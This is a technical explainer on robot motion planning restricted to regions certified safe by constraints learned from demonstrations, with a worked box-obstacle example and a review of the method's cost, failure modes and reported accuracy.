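# Planning only inside regions certified safe by demonstrations: feasibility, cost, transfer and bounded risk

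## What is a guaranteed-safe region, and how do demonstrations define one?

Learning from demonstration is the branch of robotics in which a robot acquires a skill from recorded examples of someone performing it. Most researchers in the field try to recover the demonstrator's aims as a cost function, which assigns each possible motion a number that the demonstrator presumably kept low, such as the length of the path or the effort of the motors. A smaller group tries to recover the demonstrator's constraints, which are hard limits on where a robot may go or how it may move. A robot may not break a constraint, even to achieve a lower cost. Once it has recovered a constraint, it can plan its own motions between places the demonstrator never visited and still respect that constraint.

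Demonstrations seldom determine the constraint uniquely. If someone steers a robot arm around an obstacle a few times, obstacles of many shapes and sizes could explain the motions. A cautious planner can use only the states (positions, joint angles, speeds) that would be safe under every candidate constraint. These states form the certified-safe region, and a plan that stays inside it is safe whichever candidate is the real one.

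The idea goes back to *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), a University of Michigan paper that posed the problem of recovering a single constraint shared by many tasks. Its example is a self-driving car that must avoid the scene of an accident whatever its destination. One could instead add the accident scene to the cost function as a penalty, but then it is unclear whether the demonstrator swerved to avoid the penalty or to reduce some other part of the cost function. A penalty fitted to one task also may not carry over to a task with a different cost function. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2019) compared the two approaches and found that learning the constraint as a penalty can lead to unsafe behaviour.

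### The demonstrator's problem

The method starts from a model of the demonstrator. Given a task, such as moving from a certain start to a certain goal, the demonstrator chooses the trajectory ξ (the whole sequence of states and controls) that solves this problem:

minimise c(ξ), subject to the known constraints and to every state on ξ lying in S(θ*).

The known constraints cover the robot's dynamics, its motor limits, and the start and goal. The learner cannot observe the true safe set, but it has a parameterization, which is an assumed family of constraint shapes with parameters θ that pick out one member. For a rectangular obstacle on a plane, θ is four numbers, one for each edge; for a union of several boxes, it is a longer list. Each θ has its own safe set S(θ), and the true safe set is S(θ*), where θ* is the true value of the parameters. The start, goal and cost may change from task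 to task while θ* stays the same.

The constraint can apply to quantities other than position. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) includes an experiment in which a simulated four-rotor drone had to keep each of its angular velocities within a range. In another, a robot arm had to keep its hand within limits on both position and tilt, as it would when bringing someone a full cup.

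A demonstration is a recorded trajectory that solves the demonstrator's problem, or nearly does. Most of this work makes the strong assumption that the learner knows the demonstrator's cost function. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers a neighbouring field, in which a learner infers constraints from a reward-seeking expert. It reports that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour, and that methods in that field avoid this problem by assuming the reward is observable. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) relaxes the assumption of a known cost function. Its learner knows the function's form but may be unsure of its weights.

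### How data shrink the set of candidates

The consistent set F contains every θ that could explain the demonstrations. Each such θ must mark every demonstrated state safe, since the demonstrator never broke the constraint, and must make the demonstrations optimal. If a demonstration is globally optimal, any trajectory that obeys the known constraints and has a lower objective value must break the unknown constraint, or the demonstrator would have taken it. So θ must mark at least one state on that trajectory unsafe. If the demonstration is only locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it, θ must satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum.

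Knowing only that the demonstrated states are safe leaves many possibilities for the unsafe region. In their 2018 paper, Chou and colleagues counted these possibilities on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped unsafe region. They assumed nothing about the region's shape, so it could have been any of the 2²⁵ subsets of cells (about 33.6 million). One demonstration left 262,144 candidates when the learner used only the safe cells, and 11,648 when it also used the lower-cost paths that the demonstrator did not take. After four demonstrations, 256 and 3 candidates remained, respectively. The last three candidates differ only in two cells. No task on this grid has a lower-cost path through only one of those cells, so the learner can tell that at least one is unsafe but never which.

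That count relied on listing every lower-cost path, which is possible on 25 cells but infeasible for a robot arm, so the 2018 and 2019 methods sample trajectories instead. Starting from a lower-cost trajectory, hit-and-run sampling picks a random direction in the space of trajectories, moves a random distance along it without leaving the lower-cost set, and repeats. A long lower-cost trajectory is weak evidence because the unsafe state could be anywhere along it. Holding most of the demonstration fixed and varying a single point gives stronger evidence, because the unsafe state must then be that point. If the demonstration's cost may exceed the optimum by up to a factor of 1 + δ, the learner can divide the demonstrated cost by that factor before comparing other trajectories with it, though it then learns less. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a method for controlling robots through language, still applies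 the basic rule by simulating random inputs and treating those with a lower cost than the demonstration as violations.

The KKT conditions get by without sampling. The thought behind them is that, at a local optimum, wherever a small nudge would lower the cost, something must be blocking the nudge. Write gᵢ(ξ, θ) ≤ 0 for the unknown constraint at time step i. For the demonstration ξ there must then be multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0 such that

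∇c(ξ) + Σ λᵢ ∇gᵢ(ξ, θ) + (similar terms for the known constraints) = 0,

λᵢ gᵢ(ξ, θ) = 0 for every i.

Under the second line, a multiplier can be non-zero only where the trajectory touches the edge of the constraint. So if the cost is path length and the known constraints don't explain a bend, every consistent θ must put an edge at the bend, while a straight stretch requires no edge. In the 2020 work on uncertain costs, Chou and colleagues search for θ and the multipliers together with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables are yes-or-no choices.

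Local optimality is a more plausible assumption about a human demonstrator than global optimality, but it lets the learner infer less. In a two-dimensional example from the same paper, a learner that assumes global optimality samples paths that are better by the demonstrator's objective and uses them to certify part of a box-shaped obstacle as unsafe. Under local optimality, the same demonstrations certify no area, because an infinitely thin horizontal line touching the middle of each path would explain them equally well. In principle, assuming global optimality always certifies at least as much unsafe space, but the proof requires the learner to have sampled every better path. With complicated dynamics it samples far too few, and in the quadrotor experiment the KKT method, which assumes only local optimality, learned more. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality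 and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) combines conditions modelled on KKT with synthetic trajectories that improve on the demonstrator's reward.

Uncertainty about the cost function also leaves candidates that can't be ruled out, though the number of unknown weights is a poor predictor of how many remain. Chou and colleagues tested two cases on the same demonstrations. The learner still recovered the obstacle exactly with twenty unknown weights, all positive, but recovered nothing with two unknown weights that could be negative. In the second case, the demonstrator might have wanted the longest possible path, which would explain the detours without any obstacle.

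### The three regions

Once F is fixed, every state falls into exactly one of three regions.

- The certified-safe region G contains the states that lie in S(θ) for every θ in F. In symbols, G = ⋂ S(θ), with the intersection running over F.
- The certified-unsafe region U contains the states that lie outside S(θ) for every θ in F.
- The ambiguous region contains the rest, which some consistent θ mark safe and others unsafe.

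To classify a state p, one searches for a consistent θ with the added condition that p is unsafe, then with the condition that p is safe. If the solver finds no consistent θ under which p is unsafe, p belongs to G. If it finds none under which p is safe, p belongs to U. If it finds both, p is ambiguous. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) calls a state "possibly-unsafe" if at least one consistent θ marks it unsafe, so the term covers both U and the ambiguous region.

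How far G extends beyond the demonstrated states depends on the parameterization. On a grid with no assumed shape, it does not extend beyond them, because the learner can always label an unvisited cell unsafe without contradicting the data. In the five-by-five example, the counts imply 17 certified-safe cells, all visited, six certified-unsafe cells and two ambiguous ones. If the unsafe set must instead be a single box, any box large enough to cover some far-off state might also have to cover a state the demonstrator passed through. Every such box is then ruled out, so the far-off state is certified safe without a visit. In their 2019 paper on parametric constraints, Chou and colleagues credit this extrapolation with making high-dimensional constraints learnable.

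The guarantee has a short proof. The demonstrator obeyed the true constraint and optimised under it, so the demonstrations pass every consistency test when θ = θ*, which means θ* is in F. By definition, any state p in G lies in S(θ) for every θ in F, including θ*, so p lies in S(θ*), the true safe set. Therefore G ⊆ S(θ*). The same argument shows that U lies inside the true unsafe set. The learner doesn't need to identify θ*, have many demonstrations, or assume which candidates are likely. The proof does require θ* to be in F, and a wrong parameterization or a careless demonstrator can exclude it.

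When F shrinks, G and U grow or stay the same, because each is an intersection over fewer candidates. An F that is too large does not compromise safety, since it still contains θ*, but the certified regions may be smaller than they could have been. For certain families of constraints, the exact KKT search is too hard to solve efficiently, so Chou and colleagues replace it with an easier search that admits extra candidates. Their second theorem shows that the resulting regions still lie inside the true ones.

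The argument carries over to other settings. *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions* (Zhang, Chiu and Chou, 2025) applies it to several agents moving around one another, each making the locally best choice given what the others do, and proves the same kind of containment for both the safe and the unsafe set. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) works with whole policies (rules for choosing actions) instead of single states, and needs neither a known reward nor an optimal demonstrator. Its constraints are upper limits on expected totals, so any mixture of safe policies is also safe, and the certified set consists of all mixtures of the demonstrated behaviours. Without further assumptions, no larger set is guaranteed safe. Because the method assumes so little, the learner gets no evidence about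 what is forbidden.

Other researchers represent their uncertainty as a probability distribution from the start. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) extract boundary points and slopes from the KKT conditions and use them to fit a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over possible constraint functions. They then request new demonstrations where that distribution is widest. A distribution can also be defined over F. For uncertainty-aware planning, Chou and colleagues begin with a prior over θ, treat the demonstrations as equally likely under every θ that makes them locally optimal, set the probability of all other θ to zero and rescale the remainder. If the prior was uniform, the resulting belief is uniform over F.

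### A running example

In an invented example, a robot moves on a plane, where its height y can range from 0 to 9. The cost is path length. The learner is given that the unsafe set is the inside of one upright box, whose edges the robot may touch, and that the top of the box is no higher than y = 10. Before receiving any data, it assigns equal probability to every height of the top up to that limit.

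One globally optimal demonstration runs from (2, 4) down to (4, 3), across to (6, 3) and up to (8, 4). A shortest path bends only at corners, so the two bends are the lower corners of a box-shaped obstacle that spans x from 4 to 6 and has its bottom at y = 3. The height h of its top is still unknown. The route underneath has length 2 + 2√5, about 6.5, and the route over the top would be equally long if h were exactly 5. If h were less than 5, the demonstrator would have gone over the top. So F contains every h from 5 to 10, and the belief about h is uniform on that range. If the learner had assumed only local optimality, F would also have included values of h between 3 and 5.

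This kind of lopsided knowledge is typical. Chou and colleagues illustrate F with their own one-box example, in which a demonstration and two additional safe states leave the box's upper limits uncertain in both directions.

The robot's new task is to get from (2, 7) to (8, 7). Everything to the left and right of the box is certified safe, and so is the whole passage underneath, including unvisited points such as (5, 1). Between x = 4 and x = 6, heights from 3 to 5 are certified unsafe. Heights from 5 up to the robot's limit of 9 are ambiguous, and the straight line from start to goal runs through them. With probability 1/5, the top of the box is above 9, which closes the passage over it.

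This is variant A. Variant B adds a second demonstration, a straight run along the upper limit from (2, 9) to (8, 9). A straight line is the shortest path whatever the obstacle looks like, so this run shows only that the box does not reach above 9, and h is now uniform on 5 to 9. In variant C, the learner has the same belief about h as in variant A, but a new wall closes the passage under the box, and the robot knows about it.

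| Variant | Top of the box, h | Under the box (y from 0 to 3) | Certified unsafe | Ambiguous | Certified safe above the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | uniform on 5 to 10 | certified safe | y between 3 and 5 | y from 5 to 9 | nothing |
| B | uniform on 5 to 9 | certified safe | y between 3 and 5 | y from 5 to just below 9 | the line y = 9 |
| C | uniform on 5 to 10 | closed by the known wall | y between 3 and 5 | y from 5 to 9 | nothing |

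## How does a planner stay inside the region?

Most motion planners propose a state or a stretch of path, test it, and keep it if it passes. The test is usually a collision checker, which takes the robot's position and reports whether the robot would hit a known object. To keep a plan inside the certified-safe region G, one can replace this checker with a stricter one that passes a state only if every consistent constraint marks it safe, and leave the rest of the planner unchanged.

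In their 2020 paper on uncertain costs, Chou and colleagues describe two ways to build that routine. In the implicit method, a solver checks each state the planner proposes by searching for a consistent constraint that would forbid it, without ever computing G itself. The explicit method does this search beforehand and stores the results as a set of boxes, so the planner only has to check whether a state lies in one of them.

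### The implicit route: testing one state at a time

The test uses the same two searches that sort states into the three regions. The first looks for a consistent θ that makes the state unsafe, and the second looks for one that makes it safe. In their 2019 paper on parametric constraints, Chou and colleagues liken this to consulting an oracle that returns "safe", "unsafe" or, if both searches succeed, "unsure". A certified-safe planner rejects both "unsafe" and "unsure" states, so it needs only the first search.

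In variant A of the running example, the top of the box, h, can be anywhere from 5 to 10. The straight line from (2, 7) to (8, 7) passes through (5, 7). For that state to be unsafe, h must be above 7, and h = 8 fits the demonstration, so the first search succeeds and the planner rejects the state. The second search also succeeds, for example with h = 6, so the full answer is "unsure".

The state (5, 1) is certified safe because the first search finds no box that covers it. Such a box would have to reach below y = 1, but the demonstration fixes the bottom edge at y = 3. At (5, 4), the second search fails. The state could be safe only if h were 4 or less, and a globally optimal demonstration rules that out, so (5, 4) is certified unsafe. Under the KKT conditions alone, the answer for (5, 4) would be "unsure".

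The planner can use such a test without learning the constraint. For the families of constraints that need the easier, relaxed search, Chou and colleagues cannot recover θ, but they can still certify states. The test also works when the cost weights are unknown. They become extra variables in the search, and a state passes only if it is safe under every combination of constraint and cost that fits the demonstrations.

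### The explicit route: mapping the region in advance

Testing states one by one can never cover a continuous space, so the explicit route certifies a whole neighbourhood at once. Given a query point q, the solver looks for the closest state to q that some consistent constraint forbids:

minimise ε, subject to the KKT conditions for every demonstration, ‖p − q‖∞ ≤ ε, and p being unsafe under θ.

The solver chooses ε, p, θ and the multipliers together. The distance ‖p − q‖∞ is the largest difference in any single coordinate, so the states within ε of q form a square on the plane and a cube in three dimensions. Since p is the closest state that any candidate forbids, everything closer is certified safe, and the minimum ε is the half-width of the largest certified box centred on q. One then repeats the calculation at other query points and takes the union of the boxes. A matching program maps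 the certified-unsafe region U by finding the closest state that some candidate permits.

In variant A, the closest state to (5, 1) that any candidate forbids lies just above y = 3. The square around (5, 1) therefore has a half-width of 2, so a single calculation certifies everything from x = 3 to x = 7 and from the floor up to y = 3. Query points at (2, 7), (2, 4), (8, 4) and (8, 7) each give another square of half-width 2. These five squares overlap in a chain that leads from the start, under the box, to the goal.

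Testing a state takes two comparisons per coordinate for each box. A straight line between two points in a box stays inside it, so the box also covers the space between states. The map applies to every start and goal, and new demonstrations can add to it but never invalidate it, because G only grows as F shrinks.

If the constraint is nonlinear in the state, box extraction does not work in this form, and the planner has only the implicit route. Chou (2022) explains why in *Safe End-to-end Learning-based Robot Autonomy via Integrated Perception, Planning, and Control*, a doctoral thesis that collects this line of work. Curvature in p does no harm in a single-state query, where p is a fixed number, but in box extraction p is one of the unknowns, so the solver has to handle the curvature.

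### What a query costs

Chou and colleagues timed both programs on a laptop with a 3.1 GHz processor and averaged over ten queries in each experiment. In the first, a robot arm serves drinks at a bar, and the learner has five human demonstrations and 15 unknown constraint parameters. The two programs took 16.4 and 12.1 seconds. In the second, a quadrotor flies among buildings, and the learner has six demonstrations and 23 unknown parameters. The programs took 26.6 and 43.0 seconds. It is not quite certain what each time measures, because the sentence reporting them refers both to "Problems 5/6" (the single-state query and the box extraction) and to the safe and unsafe sets.

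Either way, one query takes about as long as learning the constraint from scratch, which took 17.2 seconds for the arm and 19.4 for the quadrotor, because each query is the original learning problem with a condition or two added. The number of unknowns in the program grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations, so adding demonstrations to enlarge G also makes every query slower.

The implicit approach is too slow for the arm. Checking one candidate path of 100 states at 12.1 seconds per state would take 20 minutes, and a planner goes through many candidates. Extracting 50 boxes at 16.4 seconds each would take under 14 minutes and only has to be done once. Chou and colleagues used the explicit approach in both experiments, giving the extracted boxes to a sampling-based planner for the arm and to a trajectory optimiser for the quadrotor.

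### A planner with the query inside it

A third experiment in the same paper tests the implicit route. A seven-jointed arm is moving a heavy object near some glassware, and the centre of mass of its end effector (the hand or tool at the end of the arm) must stay outside an upright elliptical cylinder that encloses the glasses. In horizontal coordinates x and y, the true constraint is

0.5x² + 2y² − 2.2y + 0.505 > 0.

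This describes everything outside an ellipse centred on (0, 0.55), which extends about 0.45 from its centre along x and 0.22 along y. The constraint is quadratic in the position, and only single-state queries work for curved constraints like this. Chou and colleagues used the relaxed KKT search with two demonstrations, and the queries recovered the whole safe set and the whole unsafe set.

They planned with STOMP, a trajectory optimiser that repeatedly perturbs its current path at random and shifts it towards the variants that score best. They replaced its usual collision checker with the query, which took 0.073 seconds on average, over 200 times faster than the slower of the arm bartender's two query times. The paper shows two new trajectories, which took 2 and 6 minutes to plan.

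If STOMP spent all of that time on queries, it made at most about 1,600 for the first plan and 4,900 for the second. With the bartender's constraint, at 12.1 seconds a query, the same numbers of queries would take roughly five and a half hours and 17 hours. So the implicit route is practical when the query is small, as it was here, with two demonstrations and one constraint on one point of the arm. Chou and colleagues suggest that the solver could save more time by starting each query from the previous solution, because STOMP samples states close to those it has just tested.

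Two plans are thin evidence, and the setting was easy. The demonstrations had determined the constraint completely, so G was as large as the true safe set and staying inside it ruled out no safe plans. The experiment shows that an ordinary optimiser can run with the query as its checker, but it doesn't test how well the optimiser works when the query returns "unsure" for much of the space.

### What a map leaves out

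A finite set of boxes usually covers only part of G. Plans within the boxes are still safe because every box lies inside G, but planning can fail even when G contains a path. Suppose that in variant A the learner skips the query point (2, 4). The square around the start ends at y = 5, and the one under the obstacle reaches no higher than y = 3. No box connects them on the left-hand side, so the planner reports that no path exists, although the whole strip between them is certified safe. A failure on a partial map is therefore weak evidence that G contains no path. The remedy is to extract more boxes, each of which requires solving one more program.

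The shape of the boxes adds to the loss. Each box has the same half-width in every coordinate, so a nearby obstacle in one direction shrinks the box in all of them. Moving the query point from (5, 1) to (5, 2) cuts the half-width from 2 to 1, even though the passage is just as wide. In variant B, the line y = 9 above the obstacle is certified safe but the states just below it are ambiguous, so the box around (5, 9) has zero width, and no number of boxes can cover the line. The implicit query accepts (5, 9) immediately because no consistent h is above 9. But a planner that samples states at random would almost never land exactly on the line, so it would need another way to select states there.

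Chou and colleagues (2019) give a quicker way to map G when the obstacle is known to be a single box. Starting from a certified-unsafe state, the method searches outwards in both directions along each of the n coordinates until it reaches certified-safe states. Everything outside the smallest box containing the 2n end points is then certified safe. The method is exact in variant A, where the candidates differ only in height. Searches from (5, 4) stop at x = 4, x = 6, y = 3 and y = 10. When the candidates are offset from one another, the method misses some certified-safe states. In Chou and colleagues' example of two overlapping boxes, the corners of the rectangle drawn around the pair are certified safe because they lie in neither box, but the method leaves them off the map.

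A planner can also map the candidates instead of the states. In their 2020 paper on uncertainty-aware planning, Chou and colleagues find the largest box in parameter space in which every θ is consistent, remove it, and repeat until no consistent θ remains. They prove that when the obstacle is a union of boxes, the search ends after finitely many rounds and the boxes it finds cover all of F. They built the method to obtain a belief for planning with risk, but it would also work for a certified-safe planner. Each box of parameters contains one θ that makes the obstacle largest, and a state outside all of these largest obstacles is certified safe. In variant A, F is the single interval from 5 to 10, so a state is certified safe if it lies outside the obstacle with h = 10. This check is fast and avoids the gaps that a patchwork of squares leaves.

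All of these methods slow down as the obstacle becomes more complex. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2021) gives the example of a quadrotor avoiding a tree that would take a "prohibitive number of boxes" to represent. It replaces the boxes with a Gaussian process and plans for a chosen probability of safety, so it no longer strictly certifies that the plan is safe.

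Some newer work plans without using the whole consistent set. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) learns a single set of constraint parameters from video. Its planner keeps a margin from the learned limits, and the size of the margin depends on how much error has built up in the planner's motion predictions. The margin guards against prediction errors, but it gives no guarantee if the true constraint is a different one that explains the video equally well, which is the risk G was meant to rule out.

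### When the planner finds no path

When the mapped region is too small to contain a path, Chou and colleagues fall back on planning again while avoiding only the states certified unsafe. The resulting trajectory may cross ambiguous states, and they claim only that it is "not definitely unsafe".

Variant C shows how weak that assurance is. With the passage under the obstacle closed, no certified path leads from (2, 7) to (8, 7). The certified-unsafe region runs from y = 3 to y = 5, so the fallback accepts the straight line at y = 7. But h is uniform on 5 to 10, and the line hits the obstacle whenever h is above 7, which has probability 3/5. A detour along y = 9 would fail with probability 1/5. The fallback still selects the straight line, because both paths avoid the certified-unsafe region and the straight one is shorter.

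A path that avoids every state listed in U may still be definitely unsafe. If the map of U is incomplete, the path may cross an unlisted state that all candidates forbid. Even if the map is complete, a path can be certain to break the constraint without containing any state that is certain to be unsafe. In the five-by-five grid, for example, two cells remained ambiguous after four demonstrations, but at least one of them was unsafe under each of the three remaining candidates. A path through both cells therefore avoids U but is certain to break the constraint. Ruling this out would require testing the path as a whole, by searching for a single consistent θ that marks all of its states safe.

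## Is everything inside the region in fact safe?

The guarantee for the certified-safe region G holds only if the consistent set F contains the true parameters θ*. If a wrong parameterization or an imperfect demonstrator excludes θ*, the learner can certify the inside of an obstacle as safe with no sign of error in its calculations. Even if F contains θ*, the guarantee covers only the individual states in a plan. The robot could still hit something between those states, drift off the plan, or enter a safe state too fast to stop.

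### An obstacle outside the model

In variant A of the running example, suppose a crate stands to the left of the box, spanning x from 2.5 to 3.5 and y from 5 to 6. The demonstrated path passes more than one unit below the crate and is still the shortest route to its goal, so the demonstration is the same as it would be without the crate. The learner assumes a single box, and the path's two bends fix the box's sides at x = 4 and x = 6. Every θ consistent with the demonstration therefore marks everything left of x = 4 as safe, including the space the crate occupies. The shortest certified path for the new task starts with a straight line from (2, 7) to (4, 3), which cuts through the crate.

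Researchers often don't know how many boxes they need. In their 2019 paper on parametric constraints, Chou and colleagues start with one and add another whenever the solver finds no arrangement that explains the data. The final number is only a lower bound on the number the true constraint requires, because the data can't reveal an obstacle that no demonstrator had to avoid. In their 2020 experiment with a quadrotor among buildings, they began with one box for position and learned from the solver's failure that they needed a second. That worked only because both buildings had affected the demonstrated flights.

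Two theorems in the 2019 paper show that the certified safe and unsafe regions still lie inside the true ones if the learner assumes too many boxes, but may not if it assumes too few. Chou and colleagues prove the second result with two obstacles and a one-box learner. If the data imply that a state in each obstacle is unsafe, the single box must cover both states and everything between them, including free space. They also prove that if the learner uses the fewest boxes that explain the data, each box it recovers touches a real obstacle, though it may still miss other obstacles.

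One remedy is to assume more boxes than the constraint could need. Chou and colleagues note that even a very loose upper bound on the number of boxes restores the guarantee, though G may then be small. A single spare box can shrink G to almost nothing. The learner can place it around any unvisited state and make it small enough to miss every demonstrated state. The demonstrations remain optimal, because an extra obstacle off the path doesn't improve any alternative. So for every unvisited state, some consistent θ marks it unsafe, and only the demonstrated states stay certified. In variant A, the certified part of the passage under the box would shrink to the line the demonstrator took. Setting a minimum box size would help only in gaps too narrow to hold such a box. The learner can extrapolate beyond the demonstrated states only by assuming that every obstacle has already affected a demonstration.

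An experiment with a U-shaped obstacle shows this trade-off. The obstacle consists of three boxes, but the learner wasn't told the number. After two demonstrations it used two boxes, which covered too much space, so its accuracy fell. The third demonstration forced it to add a third box, which removed the error, but the certified regions then covered less of the true regions. So a demonstration that changes the parameterization can shrink G, which cannot happen when the parameterization is fixed.

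A diagonal obstacle is harder because no finite number of upright boxes can match it exactly, so the theorem for known parameterizations never applies. The learner needed 3, 5, 6 and 6 boxes with one, two, three and four demonstrations, respectively. The repeated 6 doesn't mean the learner has found the right number.

Some learners treat unfamiliar space as unsafe instead. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, represent the constraint with a neural network and assume no particular shape. They train the network to distinguish states experts visit from states a simulated robot visits. In a test with one round obstacle, the experts' paths were concentrated around the obstacle, and the network also marked areas farther away as unsafe. A network that did the same in the running example would keep the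 robot away from the crate, but there would be no proof that the states it marks safe are safe.

### Demonstrations that are not quite optimal

A slightly suboptimal demonstration can also lead the learner to rule out the true constraint. Suppose the real box in variant A spans x from 3.5 to 6.5 and y from 3.25 to 7. The demonstrated path is still safe and touches the lower corners of the box, but it dips slightly further than it needs to, which makes it 1.9% longer than the shortest path. A learner that assumes the path is exactly optimal treats the bends at (4, 3) and (6, 3) as the corners of the box, so it certifies the strip between x = 3.5 and x = 4 as safe. Its plan for the new task passes through (3.75, 3.5), which is inside the real box.

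A sampling method that discounts the demonstrated cost by at least 1.9% would keep the real box in F, but this requires knowing how large a discount to use. When Chou and colleagues recorded five human demonstrations for a robot arm, they counted a path as a violation only if its cost was less than 0.9 times the demonstration's. This is valid if every demonstration's cost is at most about 11% above the optimum. They attribute some of the resulting errors to not knowing how far the demonstrations actually were from optimal.

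Another option is to make the evidence probabilistic. In their 2019 comparison of grid and parametric methods, Chou and colleagues recorded people steering a simulated car around an obstacle. They treated paths below 0.9 times the demonstrated cost as certainly unsafe. Above that level, the assumed probability that a path was unsafe fell steadily to zero at the demonstrated cost. This gives an estimate of the constraint without a guarantee, and its error was the largest among the experiments for which they reported this measure.

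The KKT method has no comparable margin. If demonstrations don't satisfy the KKT conditions exactly, it picks the parameters that minimise the total violation. Chou and colleagues say it is hard to guarantee that the resulting regions lie inside the true ones, because no general relation is known between how suboptimal a demonstration is and how badly it violates the conditions. They add that in practice the regions still tend to be conservative.

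The learner may also assume the wrong kind of optimality. In a two-dimensional example from the same paper, the demonstration is only locally optimal. A learner that assumes global optimality may extend the obstacle over free space to block a shorter path. A learner that assumes only local optimality can explain the demonstration with a thin line and avoids this error.

The running example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the top of the box is really at y = 4, but the demonstrator goes under it out of habit. A learner that assumes global optimality concludes that the top is at y = 5 or higher, and wrongly certifies the space between y = 4 and y = 5 as unsafe. Here the robot misses a shorter route but does not collide with anything. But θ* is no longer in F, so the proof no longer covers either region.

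### Measured accuracy

Chou and colleagues measure the accuracy of G as the share of its volume that is truly safe, and the accuracy of the certified-unsafe region U as the share of its volume that is truly unsafe. Coverage measures how closely a certified region matches the true one, so a tiny region can be perfectly accurate but have low coverage.

| Experiment | Method | Demonstrations | Accuracy |
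|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with limits on hand position and tilt (2019) | Sampling | 7 synthetic | G and U both fully accurate |
| Same arm and limits (2019) | Sampling | 5 human | G inside the true safe set; U slightly too large |
| Quadrotor with limits on angular velocity (2019) | Sampling | 2 | G and U both fully accurate |
| Arm pushing a block around one obstacle (2019) | Sampling | 2 | G and U both fully accurate |
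| Diagonal obstacle (2019) | Sampling, adding boxes | 4 synthetic | Similar to a neural network |
| Arm serving drinks (2020) | KKT | 5 human | G and U both match the true sets |
| Same arm (2020) | Sampling | 5 human | Drops when safe paths count as violations |
| Quadrotor among buildings (2020) | Sampling | 6 synthetic | Fluctuates greatly as demonstrations are added |

The first three results are weaker evidence than they appear. In those experiments, the safe set is a box of permitted values. Any box that contains all the demonstrated states must also contain the smallest box around them, so the smallest box is safe whether or not the demonstrations were optimal. With the sampling method, G is this smallest box, so its perfect accuracy follows from the geometry and does not test the optimality assumption. The block-pushing experiment is a better test because the box there is an obstacle,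 but it has only two demonstrations.

The KKT result for the arm serving drinks is the most encouraging, because Chou and colleagues used imperfect human demonstrations, for which they have no proof. The sampling method did worse on the same data. Some of the lower-cost paths it classified as violations were actually safe, and it never learned that the bar top and the cabinet were obstacles. With the quadrotor, it had trouble distinguishing several constraints, and new data could change which constraint it identified as violated by the same path.

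The 2019 paper also compares its method with a neural network, but it scores the two with different measures. For the network, Chou and colleagues report the share of truly safe states that it labels safe. A network that labelled every state safe would score 100% on that measure, whereas the measure they use for G would penalise labelling unsafe states as safe.

The researchers knew the true constraint in all of these experiments. The learner's family of shapes could represent it, given enough boxes, in every case except the diagonal obstacle. High accuracy under these conditions supports the proof and the software, but it is weak evidence about how often a real workplace would satisfy the assumptions.

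### From certified states to a safe motion

The learner also needs an accurate model of the robot's dynamics, because it interprets the demonstrator's choices by comparing them with what else the robot could have done. If the model lets a car turn more sharply than it really can, the learner may infer a nonexistent obstacle from a wide turn. The KKT method requires explicit equations for the dynamics, as Chou and colleagues acknowledge, while the sampling methods need only a simulator.

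The robot must then follow its plan closely. The shortest certified path in variant A touches the box at (4, 3) and (6, 3), so even a slight upward drift between those points causes a collision. A shortest path around an obstacle usually touches its edge. If the robot can stray from its plan by at most r, the planner can require every point within r of the path to lie in G. In variant A, the path would then pass under the box at y = 3 − r or lower.

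A plan in discrete time is a list of waypoints, and a planner that checks only the waypoints can miss a collision between them. In variant A, (3.9, 7) and (6.1, 7) are both certified safe, but a robot that moves straight from one to the other crosses the full width of the area where the box could be. Chou and colleagues note that in two of their grid experiments, the straight lines between some demonstrated waypoints also enter the unsafe set, because only the waypoints had to stay outside it. If the planner has a map made of certified boxes, it can avoid this problem by requiring each pair of consecutive waypoints to share a certified box. Without such a map, it has to test extra states along each segment, and it may still miss a segment that cuts across a corner of the unsafe set.

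The learner faces a similar problem when it converts continuous motion into waypoints. A lower-cost path may cross a thin obstacle between two waypoints, so every recorded state on it is safe. The learner still treats at least one of those states as unsafe, and may mark a safe state as unsafe. Chou and colleagues prove a limit on how far U can then extend beyond the true unsafe set, but the limit can be very loose. It was 8.2 units for a simulated car on a map about 8 units wide. They also state that G remains inside the true safe set, but their argument requires θ* to fit the data. θ* doesn't fit if every recorded state on a path treated as unsafe is actually safe.

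A robot's body raises the same issue. Chou and colleagues represented the whole drink-serving arm by 18 points to keep the calculation manageable. Certifying those points does not by itself certify the parts of the arm between them.

### States from which the robot cannot stop

A state can satisfy the constraint even though a violation has become unavoidable. Suppose the robot in variant A can change its velocity by at most 1 unit per second each second, and is at (3, 4), moving right at 2 units per second. Its position is certified safe, but it needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 units to stop, and the box is only 1 unit away. It can't steer around the box either, because it would have to move a full unit sideways to pass underneath, and it reaches the box in less than 0.6 seconds, enough time to move less than 0.2 units sideways.

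A planner that looks only a short time ahead can lead the robot into this trap. From (2, 4), half a second at 2 units per second takes the robot to (3, 4). Every state along the way is certified, so the planner accepts the plan, but when it plans again, no safe option remains. If the plan instead has to end at rest inside G, it must include the braking, so the planner detects in time that there isn't enough room to stop. While carrying out such a plan, the robot can always stay safe by finishing it and then standing still. This assumes that the robot can stand still, which an aeroplane in flight can't do, and that the obstacles don't move.

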